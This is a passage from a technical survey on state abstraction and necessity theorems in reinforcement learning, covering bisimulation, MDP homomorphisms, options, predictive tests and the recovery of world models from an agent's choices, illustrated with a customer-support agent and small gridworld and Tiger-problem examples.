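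In experiments, many more states can be merged than the bounds suggest before performance falls. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman grouped states by their optimal action values in five small environments. In one, where an agent drives a taxi and has to deliver passengers, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering performance. Above that, performance fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the task being goal-based, since the agent can't achieve the goal at all once the grouping loses a critical piece of information. In a random environment with many near-optimal policies, performance declined smoothly, but the goals of a necessity theorem are more like the taxi task.

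*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) bounds the loss even when the merged states do not form a Markov process. An agent can therefore perform well even when the table of transition probabilities between blocks has no correct entries. This is a problem for a necessity theorem, because an agent that performs well with such a grouping need not know those probabilities.

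### Errors over many steps

An abstract table that is slightly wrong about each step can be very wrong about a long sequence of them.

*Derivation.* Run the real process and the abstract one side by side, taking the same actions and coordinating their outcomes as well as possible. As long as they have been in the same blocks so far, they go to different blocks at the next step with probability at most D. They therefore agree for H steps with probability at least (1 − D)^H, and the chance of any event within H steps differs between them by at most

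1 − (1 − D)^H ≤ HD.

The same limit applies to the best chance of achieving a block goal within H steps, even for an agent that sees the raw state. The averaging argument from the exact case still works, because if each row is within D of the abstract row, so is their average.

| Error per step (D) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
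| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The closed tickets show that errors can grow this fast. If the table sets the chance of reopening to zero and the true chance is 0.001 per step, the table overstates the probability that a ticket is still closed after 1,000 steps by about 0.63.

Many goals are less sensitive to such errors. *(Derivation.)* Suppose the abstract table gives fixes a success rate of 0.7, but all the diagnosed tickets are software problems, for which the true rate is 0.8. The table is wrong by 0.1 for the hundredth fix, just as for the first, because each new ticket starts afresh. For ten successes in a row, the table gives a probability of 0.03, while the true probability is 0.11. The absolute error is slightly smaller than for one fix, but the true probability is nearly four times the predicted one. An agent could easily choose wrongly between this goal and an alternative.

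*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) also gives a bound that grows linearly with the horizon. It merges histories that agents with limited memory can barely tell apart. If merged histories are within ε of each other, merging changes a policy's value over T steps by at most LTε, where L measures how strongly rewards depend on what the agent observes. Choosing the best policy in the merged model therefore loses at most 2LTε in value. This ε compares the whole remaining future of two histories, so it already includes some of the accumulation that D leaves out.

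Error growth limits how far ahead a model read from an agent's choices can predict. *(Derivation.)* Take four blocks with no spread and an agent with δ = 0.1. Guaranteeing that predictions over H steps are within 0.1 requires each row to be within about 0.1/H of the truth. By the earlier bound for a whole row, this requires a goal depth of about 167H², which is 16,700 for ten steps and 1.7 million for a hundred. The guaranteed horizon therefore grows only as the square root of goal depth.

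Differences between the states within a block stop even this slow progress. If raw states differ from the best possible abstract table by D = 0.01, the guarantee of 0.1 covers ten steps, however competent the agent is.

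## Merging actions as well as states

So far, the support agent has had only two actions, asking a diagnostic question and trying a fix. An agent that writes to customers has a separate action for every message it could send. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. The number of diagnostic goals grows with the number of actions as well as the number of blocks, so even with four blocks and 50 tries per transition there would be about 10⁹⁷ goals.

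Having so many actions also makes states harder to merge, because bisimulation requires each action to have the same effect throughout a block. "Please restart the router" may resolve a ticket if the customer reads English, but it does nothing for a customer who reads only French. Rosas describes the same problem in walking, where advancing the free leg means moving the right leg when the left bears the weight, and the left leg when the right does.

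### Translating actions state by state

Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, deal with this by translating actions separately in each state. An MDP homomorphism consists of a function φ that sends states to blocks, as before, and, for each state s, a function g_s that sends the actions available in s to abstract actions. Each state in a block must have at least one action for every abstract action of that block. If φ(s) = z and g_s(a) = b, the homomorphism must satisfy

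P(z′ | z, b) = the total probability that action a leads from s into block z′.

The right-hand side therefore has to be the same for every state and action that translate to z and b. Ravindran and Barto also require equal rewards, which labels replace here. In their example, an agent moves around a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. Moving east from one position is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image, so the two positions can merge. No two positions could merge if the actions had to keep their names.

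*Derivation.* Suppose the support agent can send four messages, and a message in the wrong language leaves the ticket as it is.

| Message | To an English speaker | To a French speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the light on the router green?" | ask | ignored |
| "Le voyant du routeur est-il vert ?" | ignored | ask |
| "Please restart the router." | fix | ignored |
| "Veuillez redémarrer le routeur." | ignored | fix |

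The English question moves a new English ticket to "diagnosed" with probability 0.6 and never moves a French one, so bisimulation keeps all six raw states separate. The homomorphism merges the languages. The English and French questions become a single action, "ask", though they share no words. This leaves four blocks and three abstract actions, so the table has 12 rows instead of 24. With 20 languages, the 42 raw states and 40 messages would require 1,680 rows, while the abstract table would still have 12.

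Distances between states can also use translations. Rosas compares each action with its best match in the other state, rather than with the action of the same name. *(Derivation.)* If goals can mention all four statuses and the discount factor is 0.9, comparing actions by name gives a distance of 0.84 between new English and new French tickets. Comparing each message with its best match gives a distance of zero.

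### Are homomorphisms more general than bisimulation?

*Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes homomorphisms as a generalisation of stochastic bisimulations, which seems right in general. In the router example, the homomorphism has four blocks and the smallest bisimulation has six. This seems to contradict Cipollone and colleagues' statement that the two are equally expressive. But bisimulation, as they define it, relates two processes with the same actions and compares them action by action, and the earlier theorem they cite establishes the equivalence only for homomorphisms that don't rename actions.

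Renaming the actions first restores the equivalence. *(Derivation.)* Let "ask" stand for the English question in English tickets and the French question in French ones. Each abstract action then has the same effect throughout a block, so φ is an ordinary bisimulation of the renamed process. If several messages in a state have the same translation, "ask" can stand for any of them, because they all lead to each block with the same probabilities.

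### The theorem over abstract actions

*Derivation.* The theorem over blocks therefore also holds for abstract actions, with the same error bound, as long as goals are defined only in terms of blocks and abstract actions. "Try a fix on a diagnosed ticket" is still one sub-goal, but its target now includes every message that counts as a fix. The earlier conditions on actions now apply to abstract actions, so at least two must be available at the start, and some sequence of them must lead from any block to any other. With four blocks, three abstract actions and 50 tries, there are 2,448 diagnostic goals, however many messages the agent can send.

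An agent can carry out any plan over abstract actions by sending, at each step, a message that translates to the planned abstract action. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) notes that this preserves the value of every policy, not just the optimal one. The abstract table therefore also describes how well imperfect plans work.

However, somebody has to decide what each message counts as, and a bad choice can make the theorem empty.

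*Derivation.* Suppose customers respond predictably, and from any transcript the agent can reach any block with a single message. One could then translate each message into the name of the block it leads to, which would make any grouping of transcripts that respects the labels a homomorphism. But "go to resolved" leads to "resolved" with probability 1 by definition, so anyone could write down the whole table without looking at the agent. All the knowledge about customers is now in the translation, and the theorem doesn't recover the translation. Classifying messages by what they ask or propose, before seeing how the customer responds, avoids this problem.

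Messages with the same purpose will rarely work equally well, so in practice the translation will be approximate.

*Derivation.* Suppose a curt instruction resolves a diagnosed ticket with probability 0.6, a step-by-step one with probability 0.8, and both count as "fix". The earlier bound for approximate blocks still holds if η covers differences between messages as well as between transcripts. An agent whose goal is few successes will give curt instructions, and one whose goal is many will give step-by-step ones, so with 100 tries a perfect agent switches at 71, as it did when it could choose between hardware and software tickets. Requiring the agent to fix its first diagnosed ticket removed the choice between tickets, but it doesn't help here because the agent still chooses the wording. Estimating the two ends of the interval separately still works.

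### Actions that last many steps

If each token counts as an action, a reply of 20 tokens is a sequence of 20 actions. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a sequence an option when it comes with a policy to follow, a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it ends. An option could also be a whole exchange, such as "keep asking questions until the cause is clear".

Ravindran and Barto's definition covers actions of varying length. It requires merged state-action pairs to have the same probability of reaching each block after exactly N steps, for every N. *(Derivation.)* The necessity theorems need less than this. If French speakers took twice as many steps as other speakers to answer a question, but with the same results, the definition would separate the two groups. The goals that Richens and colleagues use specify the order of events but not their timing, so merged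 pairs only need the same probability of reaching each block when summed over all N. Under this weaker condition, "Next" has to mean "when the current option ends".

Discounting makes duration matter again. In a grid world that Cipollone and colleagues describe, an agent can leave a region in 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With a discount factor of 0.95, leaving has a discounted weight of 0.57 from the first entrance and 0.34 from the second, even though the agent is certain to leave in both cases.

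Cipollone and colleagues use options as abstract actions, each ending when the agent leaves its block. Their bound on the loss of value depends on the number of blocks but not on the number of raw states. However, their abstract probabilities can differ from the real ones. In one of their examples, a block contains two raw states, and the agent always passes through both before leaving. No homomorphism can merge these two states, but their abstract process still gets every discounted value exactly right. In that process, the agent leaves the block at each step with probability γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.49 for γ = 0.95. In the real process, the chance of leaving is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. *(Derivation.)* An agent that understands this environment perfectly would therefore have no reason to encode 0.49. For a necessity theorem, it is better to treat the whole stay in the block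 as one action, which ends outside the block with probability 1.

Often only part of an environment has the required structure. Ravindran and Barto describe a building in which an agent must collect an object from each of five rooms. The problem as a whole has no useful homomorphism, but fetching the object and leaving is essentially the same task in every room, so the agent can use one option in all five.

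Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, train an agent that learns options together with a model of their effects. The abstract state lists which goals are satisfied, much like the labels used here. The model uses the full current state to predict what this list will be when an option ends. Planning a second option may require the full state at that point, so the method samples one that fits the predicted list. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that this approach becomes exact if the effects of options depend only on the abstract state, which is the bisimulation condition applied to options. In three Atari games and a block-stacking task, the agent mastered more skills than the alternatives tested. The agent uses the model only to guide exploration and gradually stops relying on it, because the model may be inaccurate.

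### Recovering a model of afforded actions

Khetarpal and colleagues prove a necessity theorem for options. Each option o has an intent, a probability distribution over the sequences of events it is supposed to produce from a given state. A state-option pair (s, o) is afforded if the intent is close enough to what really happens. For example, "Pick up the block" is afforded when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The theorem recovers transition probabilities only for afforded pairs.

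An agent is (n, ζ, δ)-optimal if, on a random goal of depth n, its chance of success falls more than ζ below the best possible chance with probability less than δ. Here δ bounds the probability of too large a shortfall, whereas in the other theorems it is the failure rate. The shortfall ζ is an absolute difference, not a fraction of the best possible chance.

The theorem keeps the original assumptions about the agent's policy and the environment, except that the two actions must be afforded in some state. For every afforded pair (s, o) and every next state s′, one can then get an estimate P̂ of P = P(s′ | s, o) from the agent's choices, such that for any ε > 0

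the probability that |P̂ − P| ≥ e₀ + ε is at most ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where e₀ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

The characteristic error e₀ shrinks as 1/√n, as in the original theorem. The chance of a much larger error falls exponentially with n if δ is below ½. In the proof, n is the number of tries, so the goals have depth 2n + 1.

The exponential comes from how the proof handles wrong answers. An agent that sometimes fails may switch back and forth between "at most k" and "more than k" as k increases, so there may be no single switching point. Khetarpal and colleagues instead choose the threshold that leaves the fewest answers on the wrong side. Outside the range where either answer is acceptable, this threshold can be off by m places only if at least half the answers in some run of m or more are wrong. When failures are independent, the probability that a run of length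 m has that many wrong answers is at most ρ^m. Summing these probabilities over all runs of length nε or more gives the bound.

*Derivation.* With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the characteristic error is about 0.055 and ρ is 0.6. The chance of exceeding the characteristic error by 0.1 or more is then at most 0.6¹⁰/0.4, or about 1.5%. The proof gives this bound separately for estimates that are too high and too low, so 3% is a safer figure for both together. The bound gets worse quickly as δ rises, reaching 54% at δ = 0.2 and more than 100% at δ = 0.3, which is too large to be informative.

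These figures depend heavily on the doubtful assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. *(Derivation.)* An agent that has false beliefs about one transition in ten and is otherwise perfect fails on at most a tenth of the diagnostic goals. But the chance of a large error on a randomly chosen transition can be as high as 10%, and more tries don't reduce it.

The theorem also doesn't abstract the state space, so for an agent whose state is a growing transcript, one would still have to group the transcripts into blocks. The options and the controllers that carry them out are given in advance, so nobody has to work out which raw actions count as which option.

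The restriction to afforded pairs assumes part of the conclusion. *(Derivation.)* If closeness means total variation distance, then for every afforded pair the intent predicts the outcome to within the permitted distance. Whoever wrote down the intents and the afforded pairs therefore has a rough model of the same transitions. The theorem adds that the agent's policy also encodes a model of them, possibly a more accurate one.

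### The tabletop experiments

Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that partial models can make search much faster. *(Derivation.)* Suppose only one sequence of four actions solves a task. Trying random sequences takes 160,000 attempts on average with 20 available actions, but only 625 with five. If the five leave out a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Their adaptive version avoids this by sometimes trying the other actions. When the five are enough, it needs at most about 30 times as many attempts as the partial model, or about 19,000 here.

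The test used a simulated robot arm that had to move three, five or seven blocks close together. In the full-model condition, a language model predicted the result of any action the search considered. In the partial-model condition, the language model first listed the afforded actions, using written rules such as "a block can move only if nothing is on top of it", and then predicted the results of only those actions. Each search could run four simulations, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

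| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | search score | 0 | 3.75 |
| 3 | simulations needed to find a reward | more than 4 | 2.75 |
| 3 | calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 |
| 3 | steps to complete the task | more than 10 | 5 |
| 5 | search score | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 5 | reward when acting in the test environment | 0.79 ± 0.25 | 1.56 ± 0.45 |
| 7 | reward when acting in the test environment | −0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.62 |

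The partial model did better with every number of blocks, but the test used only four seeds and the results with seven blocks varied a lot. It needed fewer simulations but not fewer calls to the language model, because listing the afforded actions also takes calls. When a program supplied the correct list for three blocks, the number of calls fell to 15.75 and the search score rose to 5. The list must be accurate, because wrong lists made the search fail even in a separate test that used the simulator itself as a perfect world model.

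These experiments show that a language model can be more useful for search when it has to predict the results of fewer actions. They don't test the theorem about recovering a model, because the search uses the language model's predictions directly rather than inferring probabilities from an agent's choices. One could test the theorem by giving the robot's planner a choice between at most k and more than k successes in 100 attempts to stack the red block, finding the k at which its choice switches, and comparing k/100 with how often the stack stands in the simulator.

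## Text and hidden information: when the full state never repeats

The support agent's transcripts fall into a few recurring blocks because someone chose to sort them by ticket status. In most text environments, nobody has such a map from transcripts to blocks, and the whole transcript is the only state sure to contain everything relevant.

### Why raw transcripts fail

Even if there were only a few possible transcripts, using them as states would violate the assumption of Richens and colleagues that the agent can reach any state from any other, because a transcript only grows and the agent can't return to an earlier one.

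*Derivation.* The conclusion fails along with the assumption. A diagnostic goal requires N tries of one action from one state. If the state is a transcript, it never repeats, so a second try is impossible, and neither half of the goal can be achieved when N is two or more. Every choice is then optimal, so an agent's choices reveal nothing. With a single try, a perfect agent's choice still shows whether the chance of a particular next transcript is above or below ½, but the answer is nearly always "below" because almost every particular reply is unlikely.

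### Merging histories with the same future

The remedy is to merge histories that have the same future. Nayebi describes futures with predictive tests. A test T consists of a list of actions and a set of observation sequences. It succeeds if the observations fall in that set, and p_T(h) is the chance of success if the agent takes those actions after history h. For example, a test can be whether a ticket will be resolved if the agent asks a question and then tries a fix. Two histories are predictively equivalent if every test has the same chance of success after both.

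Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same action and the same observation o follow both. After that action, the chance of seeing o and then passing a test T is the chance of o times the chance of passing T after the history extended by the action and o. The product and the chance of o are the same for both original histories, so the chance of passing T must be the same for both extended histories. If we also put histories with different current labels in separate classes, the classes form a bisimulation. The theorem over blocks then applies, as long as there are finitely many classes and the agent can get from any class to any other.

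Tests about exact wording would separate English and French tickets. Using only tests about labels instead merges too much.

*Derivation.* Suppose half of all faults are in the software and half in the hardware. A patch resolves only software faults, a spare part resolves only hardware faults, and the wrong choice leads to an escalation. A talkative customer answers questions with symptoms that reveal the cause, while an unsure customer never does. Under any fixed list of actions, the two customers' tickets have the same chances of being resolved or escalated. But an agent that reads the answers can always resolve the talkative customer's ticket, while it can only guess with the unsure customer. Bisimulation over labels separates the two tickets, because a question takes the talkative customer's ticket to a block where a patch is certain to work or to one where it is certain to fail. So even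 though goals can be about labels alone, the grouping must allow for agents that react to everything they read.

### How many classes there are

A formal language is a set of strings of symbols. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn both into strings in the language. In the late 1950s, Myhill and Nerode proved that a machine with finitely many states can recognise a language exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such machine has one state for each class.

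If a string of a's and b's must contain an even number of a's, its possible beginnings fall into two classes, because it only matters whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. Correctly nested brackets have infinitely many classes, one for each depth of nesting, because three open brackets need three closing ones and four need four. A conversation has the same structure if the customer keeps interrupting one question with another and expects the agent to come back to each.

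A limit on length makes the number of classes finite. *(Derivation.)* A string of at most 100 brackets has at most 50 matched pairs, so 52 classes are enough. There is one for each depth from 0 to 50 and one for strings that can no longer be balanced.

In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about robots in deterministic environments. A robot's internal state changes with its motor commands and sensor readings. The robot is free of surprise if any two sequences of commands that lead to the same internal state also lead to the same reading. A robot that remembers its whole history is always free of surprise. Weinstein and colleagues prove that freedom from surprise is equivalent to a bisimulation between the robot's internal states and the environment's states, provided that the robot and environment together can get from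 any combined state to any other.

*Derivation.* Suppose a robot walks clockwise around a ring of five rooms, one of which is lit, and senses only whether its current room is lit. To predict every reading, it needs at least five internal states, one for each possible number of steps since the lit room, and these states form an exact copy of the ring. In a ring of six rooms with two opposite rooms lit, three internal states are enough because the readings repeat every three steps. The robot's model then matches the ring only up to bisimulation.

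If the environment has no hidden symmetry of this kind, the smallest internal system free of surprise is generally an exact copy of the environment. Weinstein and colleagues find this smallest system by merging nodes in the infinite tree of all possible histories, which isn't feasible to compute. They also assume that the robot predicts perfectly, whereas a necessity theorem assumes that it achieves goals.

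### When chance is involved

Environments with hidden states and randomness usually have infinitely many classes. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) studies processes that have finitely many hidden states, where an observer sees only the outputs. Predicting such a process optimally typically requires tracking infinitely many features of the past.

The Tiger problem, a standard exercise in planning with hidden information, shows how this can happen. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side with probability, say, 0.85.

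*Derivation.* If the agent only listens, the chance that the tiger is on the left depends on how many more times the agent has heard it on the left than on the right. This chance is 0.85 for a lead of one, 0.970 for two and 0.995 for three. Each lead gives different predictions, so there are infinitely many classes, although the tiger has only two possible positions. But if differences of 0.01 in this chance don't matter, seven classes are enough: no lead, a lead of one, two or at least three on the left, and the same on the right.

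The smallest number of groups needed for a given tolerance is called a covering number. It doesn't depend on the number of transcripts, but it can grow quickly with the number of hidden possibilities. *(Derivation.)* If a fault has four possible causes, three probabilities describe what the agent should believe about it. Dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives up to 1,000 groups. With 20 possible causes, the same division gives up to 10¹⁹ groups.

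*Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) measures the memory needed for perfect prediction by the entropy of the classes. This entropy can be infinite when there are infinitely many classes, so Jurgens and Crutchfield calculate a dimension that describes how fast the required memory grows as predictions become more exact. Roughly speaking, in a process of dimension one, halving the error tolerance requires one more bit of memory.

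Tolerance causes trouble for a table of block-to-block probabilities, however.

*Derivation.* Suppose one block contains all leads of three or more on the left. The chance that the next sound comes from the left is between 0.846 and 0.850 for every history in the block, so these histories are nearly equivalent for predicting the next sound. But a sound from the right takes a lead of three out of the block, so the chance of leaving at the next step is 0.154 for a lead of three and zero for longer leads. This makes the within-block spread η about 0.077. If the block started at a lead of ten instead, η would still be 0.075.

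A block of histories with almost identical futures can still have a large within-block spread, and a finer grouping does not necessarily reduce it. The problem comes from the boundaries between blocks, which nobody can observe. Restating the theorem to recover the probability of each observation, rather than of each next block, can avoid it.

### Goals about hidden states

An environment can have few hidden states even if it has infinitely many histories. Cifuentes proves that the error bound for agents that randomise still holds in such an environment when the agent sees only observations, as long as goals refer to the hidden states.

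The agent doesn't need to know which hidden state it is in. If there are finitely many hidden states and each can be reached from every other, random actions eventually produce all N tries. Wandering at random between tries doesn't lower the agent's chances, because each try succeeds with the same probability whether or not the agent notices the try.

An agent without memory can even need randomness to reach its goal. In an example by Cifuentes, two states look the same, but the agent has to take a different action in each to reach the goal. A deterministic policy that depends only on the latest observation never gets there, whereas one that picks actions at random gets there with certainty.

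The theorem applies even when all states in the environment look the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive, and notes that an agent can achieve a goal in such an environment without knowing that it has. The agent shows its knowledge only in its first action, when it chooses the half of the goal that is more likely to be achieved.

*Derivation.* The result extends to infinitely many hidden states if a bisimulation groups them into finitely many blocks that can all reach each other. For example, the cause of a fault may be hidden from the support agent, but goals can refer to it if the company later finds it by inspecting the device. One can then infer from the agent's choices how each action affects tickets with each cause, with the same error bound as before, even though no transcript recurs.

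Acting at random is optimal only because these goals have no deadline. An agent that picked 20-token replies at random would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts to send a particular one. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

The theorem fails in general if goals refer only to observations. When all states look alike, an agent can be optimal at every such goal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could still recover in less extreme cases.

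### Betting on observations

Nayebi aims to recover the agent's predictions rather than the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The agent sees a history and a test, and bets on whether the test will succeed. The environment then carries out the test's actions. Since the agent only predicts, the results are as much about forecasters as about agents.

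A bet is clear if the better side wins with probability at least ½ + γ, and q is the share of bets that are clear. An agent with an average failure rate of δ̄ chooses the wrong side in at most a fraction δ̄/(qc) of the clear bets, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) as before. If γ = ¼, q = ½ and δ̄ = 0.02, the bound is 6%.

Even perfect bets don't reveal the probabilities. In an example by Nayebi, the agent will see either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones. The best bet on every test is the same whether the row of zeros has probability 0.6 or 0.9.

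To get the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between a test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. For each test there are K lotteries, whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The estimate p̂ is the share of them that the agent rejects in favour of the test. Averaged over histories and tests,

mean of (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and δ̄ = 0.001, the typical error is at most about 0.07.

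The lotteries solve the problem of transcripts that never repeat. Richens and colleagues need many tries because they compare an unknown probability with a known threshold by counting successes. With a lottery, one try is enough for the comparison, so the agent never has to return to an earlier history. *(Derivation.)* The proof also treats each history and test separately. Nayebi assumes finitely many hidden states, but the bound doesn't depend on their number and would hold for infinitely many.

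This is a better fit for text than the original theorem, but it still needs well-chosen tests.

*Derivation.* Suppose each test is on whether the customer's next message will match one exact string. Almost all of these matches have a probability far below 0.05, the lowest winning chance among the ten lotteries. An agent that always takes the lottery then has a failure rate near zero even if it knows nothing about customers, like the earlier agent that always chose "at most k". Tests on labels, such as whether the ticket will be resolved, avoid this problem if the labels' probabilities vary enough between histories.

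### From separate predictions to a compact model

Nayebi further assumes that d "core" tests determine all the others linearly, and so recovers a model that one can apply to new questions rather than a list of separate predictions. The vector s(h) lists the probabilities of passing each of the d core tests after history h. For each action and observation, there must be a fixed matrix B such that B s(h) gives the probabilities of seeing that observation after that action and then passing each core test. These matrices replace the transition kernel.

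*Derivation.* The Tiger problem needs only two core tests: "listen and hear the tiger on the left" and "listen and hear it on the right". The probability that a test succeeds is a weighted average of its probabilities for the tiger's two positions, and the core tests' probabilities determine the weights. So an environment with infinitely many classes of histories can have a small, exact model. In general, the number of core tests, d, never exceeds the number of hidden states.

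The guarantee requires very accurate bets. The method uses d reference histories whose predictions form an invertible matrix S. *(Derivation.)* Suppose there are three core tests, two actions, four observations and 25 lotteries, and the inverse of S has norm 2. Nayebi's condition then requires an average failure rate below about 0.02%. Nayebi expects the linear assumption to hold in restricted workflows that someone can reset, and suggests predicting test by test in open-ended settings.

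### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi's result that memory must separate situations with clearly different bets also bounds the agent's failure rate. Suppose pairs of histories with the same last observation are drawn at random, along with a test for each pair. Let q now be the chance that the agent's memory is the same for both histories even though the test calls for clear bets on opposite sides. The agent's average failure rate is then at least qc/2 because, as in Wentworth's argument, the same choice can't be right in both cases. With γ = ¼ and q = 0.3, the bound is 0.1.

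Nayebi also proves that two agents must have the same memory, up to a change of labels, if their failure rates approach zero and neither memory contains unnecessary distinctions. The proof requires that whenever two histories differ in which bets are clear, some test has clear bets on opposite sides for those histories. Without this demanding condition, the result would be a strong reason to expect different agents to share one abstraction.

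*Derivation.* With γ = ¼, a chance of 0.76 makes a bet clear, but a chance of 0.74 doesn't. Two histories that differ only this slightly violate the condition, because the better bet is the same for both on every test. Such pairs are common when beliefs change gradually, as they often do in conversations. The result therefore suits environments whose histories fall into well-separated groups.

The theorem about memory holds trivially for a language model that has the full transcript in its context. Like the robot with perfect recall, the model can't confuse two transcripts, because it has each one in full. The bounds on bets remain informative, since having the transcript doesn't ensure that the model predicts well.

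Yamin and colleagues also give a bound for their result about agents that aren't told which of several environments, or domains, they are in. Take a state where two domains require different actions. Suppose every near-optimal policy reaches it within T steps with probability at least ρ, and the good actions there beat all others by at least a value g. If the agent's value is within ε of the best possible in both domains, the total variation distance between its memory distributions at that state is at least

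1 − 2ε/(ργᵀg),

where γ is the discount factor. With ρ = 1, T = 10, γ = 0.99, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the distance is at least 0.78.

Their second theorem recovers transition probabilities from memory, but only as finely as a chosen class of test functions allows. If the memory predicts the values of the probe goals to within ε_val, and these goals match the test functions to within ε_span, then the recovered average of every test function is within 2(ε_val + ε_span) of the truth *(derivation)*. For example, suppose the only test functions indicate which of four statuses a ticket has, and the probe goals match them exactly. If the memory predicts the goals' values to within 0.02, the probability of each next status can be recovered to within 0.04. This bound doesn't depend on the number of transcripts or on anything the customer writes beyond its effect on the status.

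### A test in a gridworld

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small gridworld where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is the end of the upper or the lower arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals which domain the agent is in, but it finds out when it enters an arm and can turn back.

They trained each type of agent for 5,000 episodes with eight random seeds. They then tried to read the domain from the agent's internal state at the fork and trained a decoder to predict the next position from the internal state and the action.

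| Agent | Success rate | Domain read correctly after the first visit | Decoder error at the fork | Error from guessing the commonest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| remembers the last few steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| no memory, but told the domain | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |

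On the first visit to the fork, all four agents that had to work out the domain were at chance, with an accuracy of 0.48. An agent that commits to one arm would succeed half the time, but the memoryless agents often failed to choose an arm before time ran out. The agents with memory separated the domains almost perfectly on later visits, and the decoder did better than guessing for all of them.

These results support the general idea, but the separation theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

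*Derivation.* The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each domain. That policy goes straight to the fork and takes the correct arm, so it is at the fork only once. An agent that doesn't know the domain reaches the fork with the same memory in both domains, because it has seen nothing that could distinguish them. By the theorem, it can't be close enough to optimal in both, so no agent in this gridworld can satisfy the assumption. Nayebi avoids the problem by comparing each bet with the best bet available after the same history.

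### Observers with limited memory

Nixon groups histories for agents with limited memory by testing them with controllers that have at most m internal memory states and choose actions in response to observations for up to T steps. Two histories of the same length are equivalent if, for every such controller, the distribution of future observations is the same after both. Nixon proves that this gives the unique smallest grouping of histories that preserves everything these controllers could observe, just as Myhill and Nerode's classes give the smallest machine. The number of classes is finite because there are finitely many histories of up to T steps.

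The grouping exactly preserves the expected score on any objective that depends only on observations and actions. For other rewards, Nixon relies on the approximate bound LTε. In the Tiger problem, the reward is −1 for listening, −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other door. Nixon sets L to 110, the range of these rewards. For T = 10 steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is then 11 points, more than the reward for opening the correct door. Nixon accepts that the bound is vacuous here, because the reward depends on the tiger's position rather than on what the agent observes.

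*Derivation.* No finite L seems to work in the usual version of the puzzle, where opening a door moves the tiger to a random side and produces an uninformative sound. Two histories can make different tiger positions likely. If the agent now opens the left door, the distribution of future observations is the same after both histories, but the expected rewards differ. Nixon's definition requires the difference in reward to be at most L times the difference between the observation distributions, which is zero here for any finite L.

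Nixon also counted the classes in the Tiger problem. The "simple controllers" in this table repeat one action, while controllers in the full set can change their action at each step.

| Steps | Histories | Classes, full set | Classes, simple controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 127 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 511 | 256 | 37 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 56 |

*Derivation.* The full set gives exactly 2ᵀ classes. We would get this count if every history before the last step had its own class and only the histories at the last step merged, since they have no future left to predict. In that case, the exact grouping merges nothing useful, probably because these histories record sounds but not actions. What "left, then right" implies about the tiger depends on whether the controller opened a door in between. An agent that only listens can ignore the order of the sounds,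 which explains the much smaller numbers in the last column.

The exact classes didn't save time either. With ten steps, finding the best policy for an objective about observations took about one second using the original histories and 20 minutes using the classes. Allowing a tolerance helped more. In a grid of nine cells, a tolerance of 1.0 reduced 85 histories to four classes, and the policy chosen using these classes was still optimal, though there were only five candidate controllers.

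The computation required by Nixon's exact procedure grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it is an open question whether any method could avoid this. If each token is an observation, there are about 10⁴⁷ histories of ten observations. Replacing the observations with four labels leaves about 1.4 million histories of up to ten observations, and each further step multiplies the number by roughly four.

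A fixed horizon also brings back the problem that states never repeat. Since Nixon compares only histories of the same length, a class at step three is never the same as a class at step five, and the agent can't return to either. The theorem over blocks therefore doesn't apply to these classes. Bets against lotteries still work, because they need only one try from each history.

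## Finding an abstraction for a real agent and testing it

For an agent that works in text, somebody has to propose a grouping of transcripts and then find out whether the theorem over blocks applies to it. As an example, let the support agent have six blocks (new, diagnosed, waiting for a part, waiting for the customer, resolved and escalated) and four abstract actions (ask a question, try a fix, order a part and send a reminder). The tester wants to use diagnostic goals with 50 tries, which have a depth of 101. The steps come in this order:

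| Step | Cost in the example | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| fix the labels | a few hundred transcripts, read twice | the two readings disagree |
| propose a map φ | from a page of rules to hundreds of trial runs | almost every transcript needs its own block |
| estimate the within-block spread | 192,000 steps | transcripts in one block differ as much as those in different blocks |
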